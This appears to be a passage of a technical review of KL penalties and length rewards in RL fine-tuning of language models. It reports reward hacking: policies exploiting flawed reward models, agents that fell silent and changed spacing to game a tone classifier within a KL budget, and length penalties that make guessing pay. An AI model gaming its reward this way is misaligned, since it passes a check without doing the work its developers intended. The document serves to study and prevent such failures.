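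Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the reward objective. They study a policy that chooses among outcomes directly and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. If p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage over the current average reward, then

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose B and C both have a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 9% and 1%. Each has an advantage of 0.9, but multiplying by probability gives B a term of 0.081 and C a term of 0.009. B's lead over C grows only because B was already more common. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure".

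The theorem covers only expected reward, and adding a penalty changes the objective. With the penalty, the ratio of B to C has a definite optimum of 9 to 1, so the penalty prevents some collapse here but can't make B and C equally likely.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group of rollouts. In the ideal case, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good endings, this reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method makes small rewards for wrong answers risky. If one correct answer earns 1 and fifty wrong ones each earn 0.1 for good layout, the correct answer gets only a sixth of the probability.

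### When the reference model predicts the wrong things

A reference model that people trust because it imitates human writing still only predicts what humans would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such a model while behaving very differently from the people the model imitates.

Suppose those people never take a certain action, and the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the predictor is only log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01, so the predictor seems excellent. A policy identical to the predictor incurs no KL penalty, yet it takes the action 1% of the time, and its divergence from the people is infinite. Reinforcement learning can then make the action far more common, since the penalty for taking it every time is at most β log 100, or about 4.6β.

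Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful predictor has to make this kind of error. Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data well can be modified so that the imitated person behaves normally until some event happens for the first time, then does whatever earns the most reward. Since the event has never happened, the modified hypothesis fits the data equally well. It gets less weight only because its program is longer, and each extra bit halves the weight.

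If the change takes 20 bits, the modified version has about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then maximise reward with a total KL divergence of about log 2²⁰ ≈ 13.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This total stays the same however long the agent continues afterwards. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and by the theorem this reduction is extremely slow.

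The team looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent received a reward of up to 1 for each student reply with a positive tone. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the team set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the agent's KL divergence from it over the whole 256-token conversation, instead of using a penalty with a fixed β.

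The agents learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the tone classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Silent turns use few tokens, so the agent could fit many of these replies into a conversation. It used most of its KL allowance on the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

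A KL limit of 10 nats lets an agent do in every conversation something the reference model does in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcripts over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agents did exploit a simple pattern that the predictor hadn't ruled out, but that pattern was silence, which is simple whatever the reward. The theorem relies on reward-seeking itself being simple. The ideal predictor is also impossible to build. Still, the result gives engineers a reason to track KL per conversation as well as per token. When the team made conversations longer without raising the limit on total KL, the average KL per token fell, but silence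 became no less frequent.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to some alternatives. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A KL limit at least rules out actions the reference policy would never take. They propose a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

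A reference model can also be too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied policies with continuous actions, such as joint movements, where the reference predicts an average action and a spread around it. The study fixed the average at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance and then reduced the spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients grew very large, and performance suffered. This happens because the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width, with a fixed distance between their centres, rises as the curves narrow. If the centres are 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 when the width is 0.1 and 50 when it is 0.01.

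### Optimising a flawed reward

The penalty is also meant to keep the policy on text where the reward model's scores are reliable. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a bound on the average error. If h(y) is the size of the reward model's error on output y, then for every λ > 0

E_π[h] ≤ (1/λ) [D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λh)]]

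Suppose the reward model overrates one in every 10,000 of the reference model's outputs by 5 points and scores the rest correctly. With the best choice of λ, the average error is at most about 0.11 points at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats and 0.78 points at 1 nat. A policy can reach these limits. At 1 nat, it can produce the overrated outputs 16% of the time, compared with 0.01% before training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then trained language models to maximise a proxy's score. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

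Gao and colleagues also repeated the training with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so runs with a penalty looked better without being better. The penalty also made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score resembled stopping early. They warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

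We can reproduce the rise and fall with the three outputs. Suppose the scores of 0 for A and 1 for B are correct, but C, which scores 2, has a true value of −2.

| Policy | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Optimum at β = 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.20 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 1.81 | −1.54 |

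A strong penalty keeps the harm from C small, but it also limits how often the model produces B, the output we want. The highest true value at any β is about 0.09. If we instead corrected C's score to −2 and kept β at 0.5, the true value would be 0.42.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet also argue that a KL limit only restricts how far training can pursue a flawed reward, and that it can suppress real improvements. Their method changes the reward instead. It assumes that the scores for a prompt may be wrong by a total of δ, then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy for the corrected scores. In practice, it adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the model rarely writes.

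On their benchmark, the method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method, which maximised the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. The standard GRPO recipe they describe has no explicit KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether their method beats a well-chosen KL penalty.

The method also doesn't fully repair the reward, because it still relies on the ranking of the scores. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and δ = 2, its optimal policy writes B 25% of the time and C 75%. If C is the mistake, that gives a true value of −1.25, much worse than the KL penalty at β = 0.5. The reference model's low probability for C would have been useful evidence here, but the optimal policy does not depend on it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet do use the KL divergence to increase δ as the policy moves away from the reference model and its scores become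 less trustworthy.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme rewards are not rare enough. The condition is that rewards for the reference model's outputs have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that for every t > 0,

e^{tx} × Pr(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

In other words, the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. By the theorem, for any M and any ε > 0, some policy then has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

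The proof picks a high reward level t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. With c = 1 and t = 1,000, the policy behaves almost normally 999 times out of 1,000 and earns more than 1,000 the other time, which adds at least about 1 to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / Pr(reward > t)]

The size of the penalty depends on how rare such rewards were to begin with. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^{−t}.

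| Reward level t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000027 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, raising t lets the policy achieve the same gain with almost no KL divergence, and a larger c makes the gain as large as we like. With the light tail, a gain of about 1 always requires about 1 nat. Heavy-tailed rewards also break the closed-form optimum, because Z, the reference model's average of exp(r/β), is then infinite at every β and no best policy exists. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's bound also becomes infinite if the errors are heavy-tailed.

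If the extreme rewards are errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and they think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

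They then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for text written by a chat model mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found nothing to exploit. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and more extreme scores.

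Light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which suggests that the errors in their proxies were not independent of quality. Errors also depend on quality in the three-output example, where the worst output has the largest error even though rewards never exceed 2.

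A bounded reward, such as a checker's 0 or 1, rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Clipping an unbounded reward does too, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If the engineer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

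## Setting the KL penalty's strength and implementing it

An engineer has to decide whether a task needs a KL penalty, which model to use as the reference, how large β should be, how to estimate the divergence, and whether to put the estimate in the reward or in the training loss. Some combinations of the last two choices give a penalty with no effect, and one combination can push the policy away from the reference.

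### Whether to keep it when a program checks the answers

One reason for the penalty is that a learned reward model makes errors the policy can exploit. A program that checks answers against a key makes fewer errors, so many teams that train reasoning models have dropped the penalty. The open training recipes DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero left it out, as did Mistral's team. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comedy of Estimators* that DAPO did so to allow freer exploration and use less memory. Wang, Liu and Blanchet left the penalty out even with a learned reward model. These systems show that training can succeed without a penalty, but not how much a penalty would have hurt them.

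Direct comparisons give mixed results on whether a KL penalty improves accuracy. In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find the point on a screenshot that matches an instruction. Accuracy was 84.7% with no penalty, 85.6% at β = 0.0001 and 83.4% at β = 0.04. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. Adding a penalty to the loss raised the average score over six tests from 49.5% to 50.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 59.1% to 68.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 64.6% to 61.8% for the 30-billion-parameter model.

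Some of these differences may be noise. Kang and colleagues also tried multiplying β by each response's share of the maximum reward, because they expected high-reward responses to cause the most over-optimisation. This gave 87.4% at β = 0.0001 but only 77.5% at β = 0.000001. They concluded that the second β was too small, but a penalty that small should behave like no penalty, which scored 84.7%. If that 7-point gap is due to chance, chance could also explain the smaller gaps between their other runs.

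Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, found a much larger effect. He trained small transformers from scratch to output short binary sequences, rewarding them only if the whole sequence was right. The table shows the percentage of sequences with any mistake after GRPO training.

| Sequence length | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
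| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Kaddour's models had no earlier version worth preserving, so he penalised divergence from the rollout policy, the snapshot that had generated the current batch of responses. His GRPO runs made several training passes over each batch, and the penalty stopped the policy from moving too far from that snapshot. The result therefore doesn't contradict DAPO, which started from a trained language model and dropped the penalty for diverging from it.

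Shah and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the need for a penalty depends on the age of the data. When they trained a Qwen3 model on code-reasoning problems with fresh responses, the run without a penalty did best. They then trained asynchronously, which saves time by using responses that an older version of the policy wrote. With responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training without a penalty became unstable, and a correctly implemented penalty stabilised it.

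We can therefore leave the penalty out of a first run if a program checks the answers and the responses are fresh, but we should test one if the run reuses batches or trains asynchronously. A penalty towards the original model may also protect its tone and its skill at unrelated tasks, which none of these tests measure.

### Choosing the reference

A penalty towards the original model limits how far the policy can drift over the whole run. A penalty towards the rollout policy limits only each update. If every round of training reaches its optimum and the next round uses the result as its reference, then after n rounds the policy is proportional to

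π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/n towards the original model. In the last section's three-output example, a penalty with β = 1 towards the original model keeps the highest-scoring output, C, at 6.1% however long training lasts. With a new reference after every round, C reaches 83.7% after four rounds.

Resetting the reference to the current policy at intervals is a compromise. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the accuracy gap between training with and without a penalty, probably because each reset permits more drift. A team should therefore avoid resets if it wants to preserve the original model's habits. If it only wants stable updates, it can use the rollout policy as the reference and avoid keeping a separate reference model in memory.

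### Fixed and adaptive β

With a fixed β, the engineer chooses how much reward one nat of divergence costs and lets training determine the final distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they instead chose a target distance and adjusted β with a controller:

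e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the measured divergence is 12 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. Because of the clipping, β needs about 35 updates to double. One noisy measurement therefore has little effect on β, but a badly chosen starting value takes a while to correct.

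The right KL target depends on the length of the text. Ziegler and colleagues used 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations, which allows a third of a nat per token. The same target for 1,000-token solutions allows only 0.008 nats per token. A controller also adjusts the penalty to reach its target instead of trading reward against divergence at a fixed rate, so it will allow the same drift for a poor reward as for a good one.

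Fixed values of β don't transfer well between algorithms either. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged. If half the answers to a prompt are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and β = 0.04 acts like 0.02 on the original reward scale. If 5% are correct, it acts like 0.009. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Shah and colleagues tested β from 0.05 to 1 in runs with fresh data, and smaller values gave higher accuracy in both set-ups that trained stably.

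### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

Computing the exact divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens the policy has sampled. The two common estimators are

k1 = log(π/π_ref)

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

Both have the right average, because the average of π_ref/π over the policy's own samples is 1. k3 is never negative and usually varies less. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and training has made it favour A.

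| Token | Trained policy | Reference | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.609 | 2.391 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Changing the policy changes the average KL estimate by changing both the estimate for each token and how often the model samples that token. When an engineer adds the estimate to the loss, the software differentiates it only for the tokens already sampled, so the gradient leaves out the change in sampling frequency. When the estimate is in the reward, the algorithm treats it as a fixed score and adjusts how often each token appears, so the gradient leaves out the change in the estimate itself.

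For k1, the first effect averages to zero:

E[∇k1] = E[∇ log π] = Σ π ∇ log π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

A k1 penalty in the loss only adds noise, whatever the value of β. Its gradient averages to zero because the reference's probabilities are constants and the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. The log still shows a plausible KL value, so the penalty appears to be on. In the reward, k1 works correctly because the gradient term it omits is the one that averages to zero.

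Tang and Munos tested this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), using small problems where they could calculate the exact answer. They started a policy far from the reference and trained it only to reduce the divergence. With k1 in the loss, the divergence rose, probably because the noise made the policy drift randomly.

k3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference, but it follows the gradient of the forward KL instead of the usual reverse KL. When Tang and Munos added a reward, training converged to the forward-KL optimum described in the last section and not to the intended one.

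By contrast, a third estimator, k2 = ½ (log(π/π_ref))², has the wrong average (0.285 instead of 0.368 in the example), but its gradient, log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π, has the correct average. It therefore works well as a loss on a single choice but poorly for logging the divergence.

### Reward or loss: the four combinations

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with five fresh responses per prompt and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The table shows their results alongside the average gradient for the two-token example with respect to the model's raw score for A. A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference, and the correct value is 0.198.

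| Set-up | Gradient in the example | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's training was more stable, and the runs that stayed stable performed about as well as training with no penalty, as the calculation predicts.

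Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse with k3 in the reward. The example shows how the bias can do this. The trained policy rarely writes B, so k3 gives B the largest penalty, which makes it rarer still. k1, by contrast, gives B a negative penalty, which makes it more common. k3 in the reward can push the wrong way when training has made the policy more certain than the reference, as reinforcement learning often does.

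The team then compared the two stable set-ups on mathematics tests (MATH500 and MATH²) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss for both models. The figures are relative improvements, so a gain of 19% would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%.

| Model | Mathematics | Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
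| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to the unbiased gradient, but some of it may come from a weaker penalty, because the same β can give penalties of different strengths. In the two-token example, the penalty is twice as strong with k3 in the loss as with k1 in the reward. Smaller penalties also did better throughout Shah and colleagues' experiments. A comparison at equal measured divergence would separate the two explanations.

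Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient with fresh data. For k3, the two values in the example add up to 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198. In a shorter test on Qwen at β = 0.1, every unbiased set-up beat k3 in the loss alone. The asynchronous runs, at β = 0.005, gave the same ranking as the main experiment. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but not with the other two set-ups.

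To use k1 in the reward in VeRL or SkyRL, an engineer sets use_kl_in_reward to True and selects the k1 estimator, which is named "kl" in VeRL and "k1" in SkyRL. In OpenRLHF, the engineer selects "k1" and must leave the KL loss option off.

### Group normalisation changes the advice

Yao and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward before GRPO's normalisation, and training collapsed for all three of their models. Shah and colleagues probably got a different result because their algorithms subtracted a group average from the rewards but did not divide by the standard deviation.

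Suppose four responses to a prompt are all wrong, their log ratios add up to 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and β is 0.001. The penalties differ by at most 0.0004, but they are the only differences in reward within the group, so dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The advantages would be the same at β = 0.000001. Lowering β therefore can't stop the penalty from determining the update on such prompts.

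Yao and colleagues instead normalise the checker's scores first and then subtract the penalty from each token's advantage:

A_t = A − β Σ_{j≥t} log [π(y_j) / π_ref(y_j)]

Here A is the response's ordinary GRPO advantage, and each probability depends on the preceding text. The sum runs from the current token to the end because an early token affects which tokens the model writes later, and therefore their divergence. A separate loss on each token misses this effect, even with k2. Tang and Munos make the same point about sequences.

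This method averaged 52.2%, 66.6% and 72.6% on the small, medium and large models. Compared with putting the penalty in the loss, it scored almost 11 points higher on the large model and nearly 2 points lower on the medium one. The paper's uncertainties come from resampling the answers, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. Still, the calculation alone is a good reason to keep the KL penalty out of a reward that the algorithm will divide by its standard deviation.

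### How the penalty affects length

A KL penalty in the reward adds up over tokens, so it can favour short responses. Suppose the log ratio averages 0.005 per token and β is 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1 for a 200-token response and 0.5 for a 1,000-token response. If both are correct and earn 1 before the penalty, the short one's total reward is 0.4 higher.

With k1, this preference should fade as training approaches its optimum, where the probability ratio between two equally rewarded responses is the same as in the reference model, whatever their lengths. The preference can also reverse if training has made long responses less likely. Their log ratios are then mostly negative, and at −0.005 per token the 1,000-token response gains 0.5, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model's usual length. k3 is never negative, so when it is used in the reward, every token whose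 probability has changed adds to the penalty.

Dividing the sum by the response's length creates a different problem, because an averaged penalty in the reward encourages padding. If 20 tokens in a 100-token response each have a log ratio of 1 and the rest have a log ratio of 0, the average is 0.2. Adding 900 tokens to which both models assign equal probability reduces it to 0.02. GRPO's original formula also averages over the response, but it does so in the loss, where the penalty adjusts individual token probabilities rather than scoring the whole response. There, averaging only weakens the penalty's effect on each token of a long response.

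An engineer can check for these effects by plotting the KL penalty against length for responses to the same prompt with the same checker score. If the penalty differs between short and long responses by a noticeable fraction of the reward for a correct answer, it is acting as a length term.

### Finding a faulty set-up from the logs

The divergence should be zero before the first update if the policy starts as a copy of the reference. If it isn't, the code may have loaded the wrong model or computed the two sets of probabilities differently. A likely cause is a mismatch in sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature below 1 and built it into the initial model, so the same setting applied to both the policy and the reference.

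During training, k1 and k3 should have nearly the same average over a large batch of fresh responses. A lasting gap, or a k1 average clearly below zero, suggests that an older policy wrote the responses or that the sampling and training software compute different probabilities. A few extreme tokens can also distort k3. If a token has probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy, k3 is about 992, while k1 is −6.9 and k2 is about 24. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes this problem in diffusion language models, whose probabilities are noisy estimates. It plots the gradient's size alongside the KL estimate, since an estimator can have a reasonable average and still produce very large updates.

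Neither check can detect k1 in the loss, because the logged divergence is correct and only its gradient is wrong. A short test run can detect it by starting from a policy that differs from the reference and training on the penalty alone, with the task reward set to zero. If the gradient is correct, the divergence should fall. In ordinary runs, the warning sign is a final divergence that stays about the same when β changes tenfold. With an adaptive β, the controller will keep raising β because the divergence stays above its target. At 2% per update, β grows a thousandfold in about 350 updates, and the noise in the gradient grows with it.

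## Setting a length term without rewarding guesses and shortcuts

A KL penalty sometimes shortens answers as a side effect, but developers who want shorter answers usually add a term for length itself. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token takes computing time. A reward for correctness alone doesn't discourage long responses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer gets the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50. Shaping with a potential based on predicted length doesn't discourage them either, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

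The simplest length term is a flat charge per token:

R = C − cn

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and c is the penalty per token. At a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, using 10,000 fewer tokens raises the reward as much as getting an answer right.

### When guessing pays better than working

Suppose a model can handle a problem in two ways. Careful work takes 6,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. A guess takes 500 tokens and is right 50% of the time. Many developers gate the charge, which means that only correct answers pay it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in our notation is

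R = C(1 − cn)

The table shows the average reward for each strategy.

| Charge | Careful work | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, all answers | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, correct answers only | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

The guess wins under both charges. To find where the switch happens, let p₁ and n₁ be the accuracy and length of careful work, and p₂ and n₂ those of the guess. Measuring length in thousands of tokens, the guess wins when c is above

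(p₁ − p₂)/(n₁ − n₂) = 0.4/5.5 ≈ 0.073 with the flat charge

(p₁ − p₂)/(p₁n₁ − p₂n₂) = 0.4/5.15 ≈ 0.078 with the gated charge

Gating the length penalty on correctness barely moves the threshold, because careful work is usually right and so usually incurs the penalty anyway. Gating matters more on problems the model can't solve. If every response is wrong, an ungated penalty is the only thing that distinguishes their rewards, so training favours the shortest. With gating, they all receive a reward of 0.

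*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward given only to correct answers with one given to all answers. The correct-only reward led to higher accuracy and shorter outputs. According to the paper, rewarding every short answer makes a short wrong answer look about as good as a long correct one, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers.

If a length penalty applies only to correct answers and has no upper limit, a long correct answer can score lower than a wrong one. For example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens scores below 0.

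The threshold also varies between problems. If a 20,000-token attempt at a harder problem is right 60% of the time, and a 1,000-token guess is right 10% of the time, guessing earns more reward on average once the flat penalty exceeds 0.5/19 ≈ 0.026 per 1,000 tokens. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore favor guessing on the harder problem, even though it still favors careful work on the easier one. Before training, an engineer can sample long and short responses to a few hundred problems, compute the threshold for each difficulty level, and keep the penalty below the lowest one.

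### Limits, targets and comparisons within a group

*DAPO* (2025), ByteDance's report on its open training recipe, charges only responses that come close to the maximum length L_max:

| Length n | Charge |
|---|---|
| Up to L_max − L_cache | 0 |
| From there to L_max | (n − L_max + L_cache) / L_cache |
| Above L_max | 1 |

The team set L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens and reaches 0.5 at 18,432. Their code had been giving every cut-off response a bad reward, even when the reasoning was sound. Leaving cut-off responses out of the loss raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. A change to the algorithm's clipping raised it to 38, and the gradual penalty then raised it to 41. Because the team added these changes one after another, the last 3-point gain is only a rough estimate of the penalty's effect.

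DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that a team using 1 and 0 has to halve the length penalty to keep the same balance. Halving it can determine whether guessing scores higher than careful work. *ReSPO* (2026) uses a tighter version of the penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches 1 at 8,192, which deducts about 0.46 from careful work in our example. On DAPO's scale, careful work then averages 0.34 and the guess 0. If the same penalty were used with rewards of 1 and 0, careful work would average 0.44 and the guess 0.50. Halving the penalty would raise the average for careful work to 0.67, above the guess.

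Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe three more ways to control length. ThinkPrune has no length term. It cuts each response off at a fixed length and then checks the answer. L1 puts a target of b tokens in the prompt ("Think for b tokens") and charges for missing it:

R = C − α|b − n|

Users can then choose a length after training. But the penalty applies to responses shorter than the target as well as longer ones, so a model that can solve an easy problem in 500 tokens gets a higher reward for padding its response when the target is 3,000.

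The developers of Kimi k1.5 compared each response with the shortest and longest ones in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)

A correct answer earns 1 + βλ. A wrong answer earns βλ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short. Because the formula measures length only relative to the group's range, a 10-token gap between the shortest and longest answers in a group counts as much as a 5,500-token gap.

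Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also compare responses to the same prompt, but their penalty is gated and bounded:

R = C × (1 − ασ((n − mean)/std))

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct responses to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.73α, and one that is one standard deviation shorter loses 0.27α. Answers to hard problems can stay longer because the formula compares lengths only within the same prompt. As long as α is below 1, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one.

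The table shows when the guess starts to earn more reward than careful work in our example. For Kimi's formula, we assume that each group contains responses of both lengths.

| Design | The guess wins when |
|---|---|
| Flat charge | c is above 0.073 per 1,000 tokens |
| Gated flat charge | c is above 0.078 per 1,000 tokens |
| DAPO's charge from 16,384 tokens | Never |
| Cut-off | The limit is below 6,000 tokens |
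| Target of 500 tokens | α is above 0.073 per 1,000 tokens |
| Target of 6,000 tokens | Never |
| Kimi's comparison with the group | β is above 0.53 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | Impossible unless α is above 0.44 |

The last row follows from the bounds on the reward. Careful work earns at least 0.9(1 − α), and the guess earns at most 0.5. The protection is weaker when the strategies are closer in accuracy. If the short strategy were right 85% of the time, it could earn more than careful work with α as low as 0.06.

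Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy at the optimum, assuming that the model can learn any distribution of responses and that every prompt has a correct response available. Under these assumptions, the optimal model answers every prompt correctly, and the penalty only affects which correct response it gives. The theorem doesn't cover a model that succeeds only 90% of the time when it works carefully. For such a model, the policy with the highest reward keeps at least 1 − α times the best available accuracy, as with the reasoning-quality bonus.

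### Length pressure from averaging the loss

Training can change response length even when the reward contains no length term. GRPO's original formula averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which divides the advantage by the response's length. If correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1, each token in a short correct answer is reinforced more than each token in a long one, and each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token in a short one.

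| Response | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, push per token | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong, push per token | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

When each response's loss is divided by its length, training favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, because extra tokens dilute the penalty for a wrong answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and argued that it may explain part of the growth in response length that developers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The paper found the same division in open-source implementations of PPO, including OpenRLHF and Open-Reasoner-Zero, although it isn't part of PPO's objective. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training only on correct ones.

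The remedy, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, it also drops the division by the group's standard deviation and the KL penalty. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. Its developers had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which the original averaging barely penalised. The change raised their AIME score only from 41 to 42, but they report that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

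Removing this bias may not stop responses from getting longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that responses grew faster when training divided rewards by the group's standard deviation. The team then trained separately with only the positive advantages and only the negative ones, and the negative advantages alone reproduced the early growth.

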